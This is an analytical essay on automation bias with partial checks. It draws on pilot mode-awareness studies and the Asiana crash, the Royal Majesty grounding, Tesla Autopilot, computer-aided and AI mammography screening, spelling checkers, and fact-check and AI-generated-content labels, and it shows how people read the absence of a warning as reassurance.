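The display showed the word HOLD all along. In 2007, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens published an experiment on whether airline pilots normally read such labels. They recruited 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots, ten captains and ten first officers, from two US airlines. Each flew a one-hour trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator while a device recorded their eye movements. According to Mumaw (2000), *What's it doing now?*, the other pilot worked for the experimenters, who changed clearances during the flight and sometimes displayed an artificial mode label to see if the pilot being tested would notice. Afterwards they tested how well each pilot understood the modes.

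Pilots looked at basic flight information such as speed and altitude far more than at the mode labels. They often failed to confirm the modes they had selected or to notice when the mode changed automatically.

Pilots can look at a mode label and still not act on it. In one event, the experimenters put the aircraft into a mode called VNAV ALT during cruise, which holds the current altitude. Unless the pilot changed it to VNAV PTH, which follows the planned path, the aircraft would not start down when it reached the point for descent. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, report that only four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the right mode in time. Of the other 16, nine had looked at the label showing the wrong mode and done nothing. Many of those who failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why the aircraft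 had stayed level.

So a more conspicuous label might have helped the seven who apparently never looked, but the nine had already seen it. They may not have taken in the exact wording, or may not have known what it implied. Mumaw and Billman make the same point about HOLD: a pilot can read the word without knowing that the autothrottle has stopped managing airspeed.

The 80% failure rate comes from one event and only 20 pilots, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. The researchers also designed the event to be difficult, and a real colleague might have caught the mistake. The rate is therefore not an estimate of how often airline crews miss a mode.

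Even so, the accident investigators called the crew's missed mode change "not surprising" in their report, because research shows that pilots frequently overlook such changes, especially unexpected ones (quoted in Lacagnina, 2014, *Mismanaged Descent*).

### Boeing's objection

The NTSB identified four failures by the crew as the probable cause: mismanaging the descent, unintentionally turning off automatic speed control, monitoring airspeed inadequately, and waiting too long to abandon the landing. It also listed five contributing factors: complex systems that Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described inadequately, poor communication about the modes, the pilot's limited training in visual approaches, weak supervision by the instructor, and fatigue.

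Boeing rejected the criticism of its design. In a submission quoted by GeekWire, it attributed the accident to the crew's failure to monitor and control airspeed, thrust and glide path. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilot says landing was ‘very stressful’ before crash*, Bob Myers, Boeing's chief engineer for flight decks, testified that pilots must watch critical information whatever aids they have, and that nothing is more critical on approach than glide path and airspeed. Asiana blamed the design of the autothrottle, but it also acknowledged, as WGBH's *NTSB Too Much Technology Too Little Training Caused Asiana Crash* (2014) reports, that the crew had failed to monitor and maintain airspeed.

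This view has considerable merit, because the crew did not need to understand HOLD to see that the approach had gone wrong. At 500 feet, the engines were turning at 24% when they should have been at about 56%, and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700. Asiana's own rules required the crew to abandon the landing at that point.

The last 20 seconds are even harder to blame on the mode. The instructor saw the low speed about 18 seconds before impact. Tests showed that a go-around started 11 seconds before impact would probably have avoided the crash, but nobody advanced the thrust levers until about 7 seconds before. By then, the instructor had suspected for around ten seconds that the autothrottle wasn't working. The NTSB attributed the delay to surprise, poor communication and confusion about whose job it was to act.

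Boeing's argument from the system's safety record is weaker. The company said pilots had used the system for more than 55 million safe landings, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. That shows the dangerous combination is rare, but not what crews do when it occurs, because most landings don't depend on whether the pilot knows what protection HOLD lacks.

The objection also leaves out the mode error's probable effect on monitoring. William Bramble, an NTSB investigator, said that the pilots' belief that the autothrottle was controlling speed influenced where they looked. This fits the attention account of complacency and helps explain why the crew missed a number in plain view.

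Pilots also do not reliably catch a wrong mode from the aircraft's behaviour. In Johnson and Pritchett's *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (1995), an experimenter triggered the wrong mode during a simulated approach, which made the aircraft descend too fast. Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect the high descent rate before the aircraft had deviated significantly from its path. These results suggest that watching the basic instruments, though a sound rule, is a poor substitute for knowing when the protection is off.

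In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB addressed both sides of the dispute. It asked the FAA to require training that demonstrates when the 777's autothrottle gives no low-speed protection. It also asked for a special review of how the aircraft controls speed, and for work on low-energy alerts that account for the phase of flight.

### A ship and two cars

A similar loss of protection can last much longer than a minute. In June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston with about 1,500 people on board. Less than an hour into the voyage, the cable to its satellite antenna came loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimated the ship's position from its heading and speed but could not account for wind and current. The receiver beeped briefly and showed "DR" in small type. The officers did not notice, and about a day and a half later the ship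 ran aground near Nantucket, 17 miles from where they thought it was. Nobody was hurt.

The autopilot's own position check also became useless. It compared the receiver's position with one it calculated from the compass and speed log, and sounded an alarm if the two differed too much. Once the receiver was using the same compass and speed log, the two positions agreed however far the ship had drifted. To the officers, this agreement looked the same as it had when the satellite position was good.

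The crew can also be blamed, as in the Asiana crash. A separate radio-navigation receiver on the bridge would have revealed the error, but the officers weren't comparing it with the GPS. They also mistook one buoy for another, and the second officer reported passing a buoy he had not seen. In its 1997 report, the NTSB blamed the officers' over-reliance on the automation, the company's training and procedures, and the design of the bridge system.

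On the aircraft and the ship, the protection changed during the journey and a small label recorded the change. Driver-assistance systems can have fixed limits that are just as hard for the user to see. Near Williston, Florida, in 2016, a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 miles an hour on Autopilot, which steers and adjusts speed to the traffic ahead, hit the side of a truck turning across its path. The Tesla's driver died, as did the driver of a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot that hit the side of a crossing truck in Delray Beach in 2019.

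The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed the cars' automatic braking to respond to crossing traffic of this kind. The truck was a hazard the system did not cover, so it did not malfunction when it failed to respond. A driver who mostly follows other vehicles repeatedly sees the system work, but does not learn how it handles trucks crossing the road ahead.

The basic-monitoring objection also applies to the cars. At Williston, either driver could see well enough to have prevented the crash, and the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes Autopilot was in use. In both cases, the NTSB named the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's inattention as causes. It also criticised Tesla for letting people use Autopilot on roads with regular cross traffic, which it was not designed for.

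In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add warnings and controls to Autopilot's steering feature, and the following April, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, added tests in 2023 with another car crossing at a junction, though at lower speeds than in the Florida crashes. In 2024, the US agency issued a rule that requires automatic braking on new cars and light trucks, with a deadline of September 2029 for most manufacturers. Its tests include pedestrians crossing the road, but the only other vehicles are ahead in the same lane and facing the same way, so a car that fails to brake for a truck across the road could still pass.

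## Computer prompts on mammograms and the cancers they leave unmarked

In breast screening, a reader looks at X-ray images of each breast and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The reader may be a radiologist or a specially trained radiographer, and in most of Europe two people read every mammogram. Roughly five to eight of every 1,000 women screened have cancer, and readers miss some of these cases. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks possible tumours on the images. Radiologists call these marks prompts. Researchers can show the same cancer to dozens of readers, with and without prompts, and count how many miss it.

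The designers of CAD intended prompts as a safety net. The reader examines the images as usual, then looks at the prompts and goes back to any marked area they may have overlooked. The reader still decides what the area is. The absence of a prompt should not reassure anyone, so a reader who has decided to recall a woman should not change that decision because the software marked nothing. If every reader followed these rules, CAD could add recalls but never remove one, and it could not cause a reader to miss a cancer.

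CAD is built to find cancers, so a cancer it leaves unmarked is a failure of the check. Such failures were fairly uncommon in the R2 ImageChecker, the early product that researchers have studied most. One early evaluation found that it correctly prompted about 90% of cancers but also placed an average of two prompts on each case. Because hardly any of the women have cancer, nearly all of these prompts are false. Readers get used to dismissing them, and an image with no prompts begins to look reassuring.

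### Twenty readers with prompts and nineteen without

In a British trial by Taylor and colleagues, published in 2004, 50 readers judged 180 cases twice, once with prompts and once without. On average, the prompts did not significantly change how many cancers the readers recalled or how many healthy women they recalled by mistake. But the software had missed only about 16 of the cancers, too few to show what readers do when it misses a cancer.

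Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, therefore put together a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The software had marked ten of the cancers correctly, placed prompts only in the wrong areas on 11, and placed no prompts on the other nine. In total, it had missed two-thirds of the cancers, compared with about 30% in the trial. The readers had all taken part in the trial, so the researchers kept the rest of the set as similar to it as they could to stop them noticing the change.

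Twenty readers who judged these cases with the prompts recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% for readers with prompts in the trial. The researchers were surprised and could not tell whether the missing prompts or the difficulty of the images was responsible, so they had 19 other readers judge the same cases without prompts.

| Type of case | Number of cases | Correct decisions with prompts | Correct decisions without prompts |
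|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, unmarked | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, marked | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, unmarked | 18 | 94% | 88% |

Readers with the software missed 79% of the unmarked cancers, and readers without it missed 54%. Readers with the software also did significantly worse on cancers with prompts only in the wrong place. The difference for correctly marked cancers was not statistically significant. On healthy women's images without prompts, readers with the software did significantly better. Both this result and the higher miss rate on unmarked cancers are what one would expect if readers took an image without prompts as a sign that the woman was healthy.

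The researchers classified six of the 30 cancers as probably undetectable by mammography, after six experienced readers went through all 30 again, this time knowing where each one was. When those six cancers are excluded, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it. The gap is still large and statistically significant, but it is based on only five cancers, because four of the six excluded were unmarked.

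The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, since they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. This may matter, because readers with prompts also did nine points worse on the cancers that the software marked correctly. They recalled fewer healthy women too, so perhaps they were more reluctant to recall anyone. If we subtract nine points from each gap as a crude correction, 16 points remain for the unmarked cancers (12 after the exclusions) and four for the wrongly marked ones. On this reading, there is reasonable evidence that blank images misled readers, and much weaker evidence that misplaced prompts did.

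The mix of cases was also unrealistic. In the trial, each set of 60 had included one or two unmarked cancers and between six and 11 unmarked healthy cases, so readers had learned that a blank image usually meant no cancer. In the new set, nine of the 27 blank images showed cancer. Nobody told the readers, and many seem not to have noticed. Only ten returned the questionnaire, but four of them thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found the prompts more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting. The high proportion of cancers can't by itself explain the difference between the groups, because both saw the same images. But readers were using a rule that had worked for the mix of cases in the trial, so the 25-point gap is not an estimate of what happens in a clinic.

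### The same readers with and without prompts

The original trial allows a cleaner comparison, because each reader saw each case in both conditions. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, went back to the paper forms on which readers had marked every area that concerned them, and left out the cancers that every reader had recalled both times. The other 45 cancer cases contained 82 cancerous areas, and the software had correctly prompted 48 of them.

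With the software, readers marked correctly prompted areas 1.6 percentage points more often than without it, and other areas 4.7 points less often. Both changes were statistically significant, but they almost cancelled out, which is how prompts could affect readers' decisions in a trial that found no average effect. The 4.7-point drop is about a fifth of the gap for unmarked cancers in the 2004 experiment, which suggests the harm is smaller than that experiment implied. The 2004 images were harder, which may explain part of the difference, but the comparison within readers is better designed.

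The forms also showed that in 13.5% of the decisions to recall a woman who had cancer, the reader had not identified the cancer and was worried about something else in the image. An experiment that records only recalls would count these decisions as successes. This may be why a few of the readers without prompts recalled two cancers that the expert panel considered invisible.

### Three ways to miss an unmarked cancer

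Readers can miss an unmarked cancer by not seeing it, or by seeing it and deciding it doesn't warrant a recall. Alberdi and colleagues set out three mechanisms in their 2009 paper.

The first is reduced search, in which the reader stops before examining the whole image or looks less closely at the parts without prompts. The second is what the paper calls explicit diagnostic misuse. The reader finds a suspicious area and decides to recall the woman, but changes the decision after seeing that the software hasn't marked the area. This breaks the rules for using CAD, and the reader could in principle recognise it as a violation.

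The third is a raised diagnostic threshold, where the reader is reluctant to act on borderline signs without a prompt. It is harder to notice because it can affect the decision before the reader has looked at any prompts. The reader sees a faint irregularity and, instead of recalling the woman, waits to see whether the software marks it.

Raising the threshold for recall can be a sensible response to limited capacity. Suppose a clinic can handle 40 recalls for every 1,000 women. Software prompts lead a reader to recall eight more women, two of whom have cancer. To stay at 40, the reader drops the eight weakest recalls they would have made without the software, and one of those women also has cancer. The reader now finds one more cancer than before, but misses one they would have caught working alone.

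Readers may search less because they are complacent, but also because experience has given them good reason to trust images without prompts, or because false prompts take up their time. They may also dismiss a prompt on a real tumour if it sits among several that are obviously wrong. Alberdi and colleagues found signs of over-reliance among readers who said they mistrusted the tool, which is hard to explain as complacency.

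The right remedy depends on why readers miss the unmarked cancers. A screening programme could require readers to record a decision before the prompts appear. That would expose explicit misuse and might discourage readers from cutting their search short. It would not help if readers had raised their threshold for recall, because they would honestly record "no recall" for a faint irregularity. The extra step also takes time, which could make matters worse for readers already short of it.

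It isn't clear from the experiments which mechanism matters most. In the 2008 analysis, readers with the software were less likely to mark cancerous areas it hadn't prompted, even at the lowest level of suspicion. This suggests that they searched less, but readers who noticed an area and dismissed it would also have left it unmarked. Telling these explanations apart would require a record of where readers looked, as in the eye-tracking studies of pilots and controllers.

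### Readers who lose and readers who gain

The effect of prompts may also depend on the reader's skill. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the British trial to examine this in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*. They scored each reader's ability to tell cancers from healthy cases by adding the share of cancers recalled to the share of healthy women not recalled, then subtracting one. A reader who recalls women at random scores 0 on average, and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76 without prompts. The researchers measured each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without prompts.

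Prompts raised the share of the 45 easier cancers recalled by the 44 lower-scoring readers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered the share of the 15 difficult cancers recalled by the six best readers by 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). Without prompts, the best readers recalled 40% of the difficult cancers and the others recalled 29%. A loss of 14.5 points would put the best readers at about 26%, eliminating their advantage on these cancers.

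This result is alarming but not secure. It rests on about 90 decisions, and the researchers, who called the analysis exploratory, chose the dividing lines after looking at the data. Regression to the mean may also have contributed. They picked out the best readers by their scores without prompts, and readers who were lucky in that session would tend to do worse in the other one whatever the software did. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this unlikely to explain much, because a reader's score was only weakly related to the share of cancers they recalled. The 2008 analysis avoided the problem by scoring readers on both sessions together, and it also found that the most effective 10–20% did worse with prompts on some cancers of moderate difficulty, but it used the same trial, so it is not independent confirmation.

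In that 2008 analysis, the best readers did worse on cancerous areas that the software had marked correctly, so reliance on the absence of a prompt can't be the reason. Alberdi and colleagues suggested that prompts distract these readers, or that the many false prompts teach them to be less suspicious of a doubtful area when the software marks it.

In the reanalysis, the software correctly prompted 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 difficult ones. Most of its correct prompts were therefore for cancers that readers usually found by themselves, and it usually missed the ones they most needed help finding.

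### Older CAD in routine screening

Some studies of older CAD in everyday practice found that clinics detected more cancers with it, while others found almost no change. A large American study by Fenton and colleagues in 2007 linked CAD to less accurate reading, because radiologists recalled more women who did not have cancer. In 2015, Lehman and colleagues compared digital mammograms read with and without CAD at many screening centres. They found no improvement in the share of cancers detected or in the share of healthy women correctly cleared, according to Patterson and Kunar (2024) in *The message matters*.

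These results are a good reason to doubt that older CAD was worth having. They are weaker evidence about unmarked cancers, because an average effect near zero can result from gains on marked cancers and losses on unmarked ones, as it did in the British trial. Missed cancers are also hard to count, because a clinic usually learns of one only when a woman develops symptoms before her next screening.

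Doctors call cancers that appear in this way interval cancers, and their number is the usual, though imperfect, measure of what screening has missed. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists found visible signs of cancer in only 37 of them (31%). The other cancers had grown since the screening or had been invisible at the time, so no reader could have been expected to find them.

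### The MASAI trial

Modern systems learn from large collections of mammograms and can score a whole examination as well as mark suspicious areas. The best evidence about them comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI in 2021 and 2022.

*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, in which the software Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists looked at the images first without the software's marks and then with them. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

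In an interim analysis of about 80,000 women, screening detected 244 cancers with AI and 203 without it, a 20% difference that fell just short of statistical significance. When all the women were included, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the comparison group, and AI cut the number of readings by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper.

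The interval-cancer results followed in January 2026. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 and 93 cases. The rate with AI was 12% lower, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the result narrowly met that standard. Of the cancers found at screening or in the following two years, screening caught 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

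Most of the improvement from 73.8% to 80.5% comes from extra cancers found at screening. AI added about 1.4 of these per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers by only about 0.2. On these figures, most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have been found at a later screening, and screening is meant to find those early. Others might never have harmed the woman. At the interim stage, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Conti and colleagues saw this as a possible sign of overdiagnosis. The position paper is more favourable, because most of the extra cancers in the full results were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

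MASAI is strong evidence against the idea that partial checks in radiology must do more harm than good. When the software gave a low or intermediate score, as it did for about nine in ten examinations, one radiologist read the mammogram instead of two. This reduced human attention much more than anything in the CAD experiments did, yet the trial detected no increase in interval cancers among women in the AI group.

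But it doesn't show that radiologists read unmarked images as carefully as they would without AI. The main results compare each procedure as a whole, so a gain on marked cancers could outweigh a loss on unmarked ones. To measure any such loss, researchers would need to run the software on the comparison group's images too and compare how often radiologists in each group missed the cancers it did not mark.

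Such cancers are not rare. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study, applied two versions of a commercial AI system to old mammograms. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that readers had found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the figures were 45.0% and 44.5%. Flagging almost half of the interval cancers would help if radiologists could then see them. But the newer version did better only on cancers that readers had already found, and more than half of the interval cancers would still have gone to a single reader under MASAI's rules. Older CAD had a similar weakness with difficult cancers.

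Other programmes have also detected more cancers since adopting AI, though these comparisons were not randomised. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports detection rates of 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it in Germany, and a rise from 7.0 to 8.2 in Denmark. These rates do not show what readers missed. MASAI tested one AI system in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists, as a Barcelona breast radiologist pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). England has begun a much larger trial, a £10 million study of nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

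### Newer experiments and findings outside the software's scope

Some AI systems display a verdict on the whole image instead of marking an area. Patterson and Kunar tested this format on students, who searched 300 mammograms, including 30 to which the researchers had added a cancer. The aid flagged 20 of the 30. Across four experiments, students missed more cancers when the aid failed to flag them. The gap was larger when the aid labelled unflagged images "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" than when it displayed nothing on them. In one experiment, however, students missed more of the flagged cancers, and the researchers couldn't explain why. No group worked without the aid, so the gap may reflect help from its correct messages as well as any harm from its misses.

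Radiologists' comments suggest that the risk has not gone away with better software. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. The study was about false alarms, which made inexperienced readers more suspicious of normal arteries. But many of the readers said they weren't much concerned about aneurysms the software might miss, because they assumed its makers had designed it to catch nearly all of them.

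All of these experiments concern abnormalities that the software is supposed to find. A brain scan can also show disease that aneurysm software does not look for, and missing it would be an uncovered error in the strict sense. Neither the CAD experiments nor MASAI measured how often radiologists miss such findings when they use AI. Kim and colleagues' study shows why this should be measured. With the software, radiologists found more of the aneurysms and finished each scan in 24% less time, 136 seconds instead of 179. The researchers asked them only about aneurysms, so the study cannot show whether working faster made them miss anything else on the scan.

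## Spelling checkers and warning labels: what unmarked text is taken to mean

A radiologist who uses aneurysm software knows that it checks for aneurysms. People who use a spelling and grammar checker have a vaguer idea of what it checks for, as do social media users who see warnings on some posts but not others. An unmarked sentence or post may have passed a check or may never have been checked. Experiments with letters, headlines and pictures show how people interpret a missing mark. Most of them also show how informative the missing mark was, so it is possible to judge whether people were right to trust it.

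### Good writers and the spelling checker

In 2005, Galletta and colleagues published an experiment in which 65 students at an American university edited a business letter in Microsoft Word 2003. The spelling and grammar checker was on for 37 students and off for 28. The letter contained five errors the checker underlined, five correct passages it underlined by mistake, and five errors it did not underline, such as "role-out" for "roll-out". The researchers divided the students into stronger and weaker writers by their scores on standardised admission tests.

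The researchers expected the software to mislead mainly the weaker writers, who would put more faith in text without underlines. With the checker on, both groups corrected more of the underlined errors, and the weaker writers caught up with the stronger ones. Both groups also spoiled correct passages by accepting false corrections. But on the errors without an underline, the stronger writers' performance fell most. They found many more of these errors than the weaker writers did when the checker was off, but when it was on they left about twice as many in the letter and did no better than the weaker writers.

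The best mammogram readers in the British trial may have lost their advantage on difficult cancers in a similar way. The letter experiment was small, though, with about 16 students in each of the four groups and five errors of each kind, so "twice as many" is a rough figure.

Some of the missed errors were probably ones that no check covered at all. A spelling checker compares each word with a list, so it accepts "role" even when it is the wrong word. A grammar checker might catch the mistake from the context, but few users would know whether theirs checks for it. When Kies tested Word 2003 on the 20 most common grammar errors, it detected six, which may be fewer than users assumed. Galletta's letter contained as many underlined errors as missed ones, so it probably made the software look better than it was, at least on grammar.

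The researchers thought the students were avoiding effort. The edited letters can't show this, because a student who took the lack of an underline as evidence that a sentence was correct would have left the same errors. Research on news headlines has tested that kind of inference more directly.

### Headlines without a warning tag

After the 2016 US election, Facebook began attaching the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" to stories that outside fact-checkers had judged false. Inventing a story takes much less time than checking one, so most false stories were likely to circulate without the tag. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) asked whether readers would take a missing tag as a sign that a story had passed a check.

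In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans recruited online rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them fabricated. One group saw no tags, and the other saw a "Disputed" tag on six of the 12 false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. The average rating rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false headlines left untagged, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. These changes are small, perhaps because many participants did not notice or understand the tag.

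In the second experiment, 1,568 people who had said they sometimes share political content indicated which headlines they would consider sharing. Each person read that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines, then saw 32 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no stamps. Another saw a large red "FALSE" stamp on 12 of the 16 false headlines, and a third also saw a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of the 16 true ones.

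| Headline | Would share: no stamps | Would share: "FALSE" stamps only | Would share: "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, with a stamp | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, with a stamp | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

Stamping only false headlines raised people's willingness to share the unstamped false ones by 6.4 percentage points, nearly half as much as a stamp reduced sharing (13.7 points). Adding "TRUE" stamps turned this increase into a slight decrease.

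If a stamp lowers sharing by 13.7 points and a missing stamp raises it by 6.4, stamps reduce the sharing of false headlines overall only if at least 32% of those headlines are stamped. The same calculation for accuracy ratings in the first experiment gives a break-even point of about 21%. Both are lower than the 41% for Lyell's medical students, but fact-checkers may well reach an even smaller share of false stories.

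The calculation assumes that a missing stamp is just as persuasive when stamps are rare. It should not be, as a simplified version of Pennycook and colleagues' own model shows. Suppose that a reader gives a headline a probability p of being true, and that fact-checkers examine a share q of all headlines and make no mistakes. Every true headline then goes unstamped, and so does every false one that nobody has examined. The probability that an unstamped headline is true is

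p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − q))

In the second experiment, p was 0.5 and q was 0.75, which gives a probability of 0.8 that an unstamped headline was true. In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true. If fact-checkers had examined only 1% of headlines, the probability would have risen from 50% to just 50.3%, and readers would have learned almost nothing from a missing stamp.

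So people had a good reason to trust the unstamped headlines more, but it applied to only some of them. According to the instructions, 12 of the 20 had passed a check, and all 12 were true. The other eight were unchecked, and half of those were false. Someone who trusted all 20 equally would be right on average but would still trust the four false headlines too much.

### Studies without the effect, and labels for AI-generated content

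*Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2021) tested "Disputed" and "Rated false" tags on headlines. Both tags lowered belief in the headlines that carried them, but neither changed belief in unlabelled headlines, whether true or false. A general warning about misleading stories lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones.

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, also found no significant change in how much people trusted unlabelled headlines. In an experiment with 1,976 Americans, one group saw labels on only half of the AI-written headlines. The labels made people more doubtful of the headlines that carried them.

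That null result is fairly weak evidence. Labelling every AI-written headline lowered their ratings by 0.17 points on a six-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.12 either way. If the effect on unlabelled headlines were a third as large, as in the experiments on fact-checking, it would be about 0.06 points, and this experiment would probably not have detected it. Labels that only describe how something was made tend to have modest effects. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief in a post by 0.14 standard deviations, about half as much as the label "Manipulated".

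The question matters more now that governments are starting to require labels. China has required them on all AI-generated content since September 2025, and the EU's AI Act requires them on some kinds, such as deepfakes. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with genuine photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images. Two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images. A label lowered people's confidence that the pictured event had happened, by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seeing labels also raised confidence in the unlabelled images, by 0.019.

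People had some reason to trust the unlabelled images more, because six of the nine were genuine, compared with six of 12 when there were no labels. The rise in trust was also larger for genuine photographs (0.024) than for unlabelled AI images (0.011), where it was not statistically significant. The experiment was too small to show whether this difference is real.

Two further papers disagree about how strong the effect is. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people, in which labelling only part of the content made the rest seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found only limited evidence that labels on some political images make people think that humans created the others. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, a representative survey of 3,861 British adults, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt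 (2025) found that an AI label on a news article did not increase general concern about misinformation, as it might have if labels made people warier of everything around them.

### A false caption under a real photograph

All of these labels miss some of the content they are meant to identify. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) studied how labels on AI-generated images affect whether people believe a post's claim, which the labels do not address. In their survey, 1,354 people from the United States and the EU judged whether the claims in 24 social media posts were true. Half of the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, and in each half six claims were true and six false. A control group saw no labels. A second group saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image, and a third saw the same label with a third of the images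 wrongly marked or wrongly left unmarked.

An AI label shows how an image was made, not whether its caption is true, so even good labelling leaves a false caption under a real photograph unchecked. Yet people who saw labels were more likely to believe these captions. The researchers' statistical model implies that correct judgements of them fell by about three percentage points. For claims with AI images, correct judgements rose by about the same amount when the claim was false but fell by about five points when it was true. Overall, the labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

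This survey comes closer to testing what happens when people expect an aid to catch errors it was never built to detect, which the flight-simulator experiments did not test. The instructions said that the platform labels images that might be AI-generated, but many participants seem to have used the label to judge whether the claim was true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also suggest that labels drew attention to the dangers of AI and away from older kinds of deception. Their data can't separate the two explanations.

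The study's design may understate how useful the labels would be on a real platform. Half of the claims with AI-generated images were true, as were half of those with other images, so a label gave no information about whether a claim was true. If false claims on a real platform come with AI images more often than true ones do, a missing label would be weak evidence that a post's claim is true.

The table compares how strongly a missing mark indicated that an item was true or genuine in these experiments with how people responded to the missing mark. Before any marks were added, half of the items in each experiment were true or genuine.

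| What carried a mark | Unmarked items that were true or genuine | Response to unmarked items |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the false headlines ("Disputed") | 67% | Slightly more belief |
| Three-quarters of the false headlines ("FALSE") | 80% | More sharing |
| Three-quarters of the false and of the true headlines | 50% | Slightly less sharing |
| Half of the AI-written headlines | 50% | No significant change |
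| Half of the AI images | 67% | Slightly more belief |
| All of the AI images | 50% | More belief in false claims |

In five of the six rows, people trusted unmarked items more when those items were more likely to be true, and not otherwise. This suggests that people were reasoning sensibly more than being careless. The exception is the last row, where the labels worked perfectly but were about something other than what people wanted to know.

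### When silence is good evidence

Trusting unmarked text is easiest to justify when a check covers everything. In *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?*, Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2021) gave people an imaginary labelling system that marked every false headline and no true ones, so an unmarked headline was certain to be true. The labels widened the gap between people's willingness to share true and false news.

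Partial checks are harder to interpret. Suppose a document contains 1,000 statements, and an automatic check can test half of them, perhaps those with figures it can look up in a database. Each half has 50 errors. The check flags 45 of the errors in the half it tests and raises no false flags.

| Unflagged statements | Number | Errors | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked | 455 | 5 | 1.1% |
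| Not checked | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| All | 955 | 55 | 5.8% |

Before the check, each statement had a 10% chance of being wrong. A reader who sees no flag on a statement, and cannot tell whether the check tested it, should lower that estimate to 5.8%. This is correct given what the reader knows, but it is about five times too high for the checked statements and little more than half the true figure of 10% for the unchecked ones.

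The mistake matters when the reader has to decide what to verify. Suppose that verifying a statement is worth the effort if it has more than an 8% chance of being wrong. A reader who applies the 5.8% average to every statement verifies nothing and leaves all 55 errors in place. A reader who knows which statements the check tested will verify the 500 it didn't test, and could find 50 errors. If the threshold were 3%, the first reader would verify all 955 statements, including the 455 tested ones, which contain only five errors.

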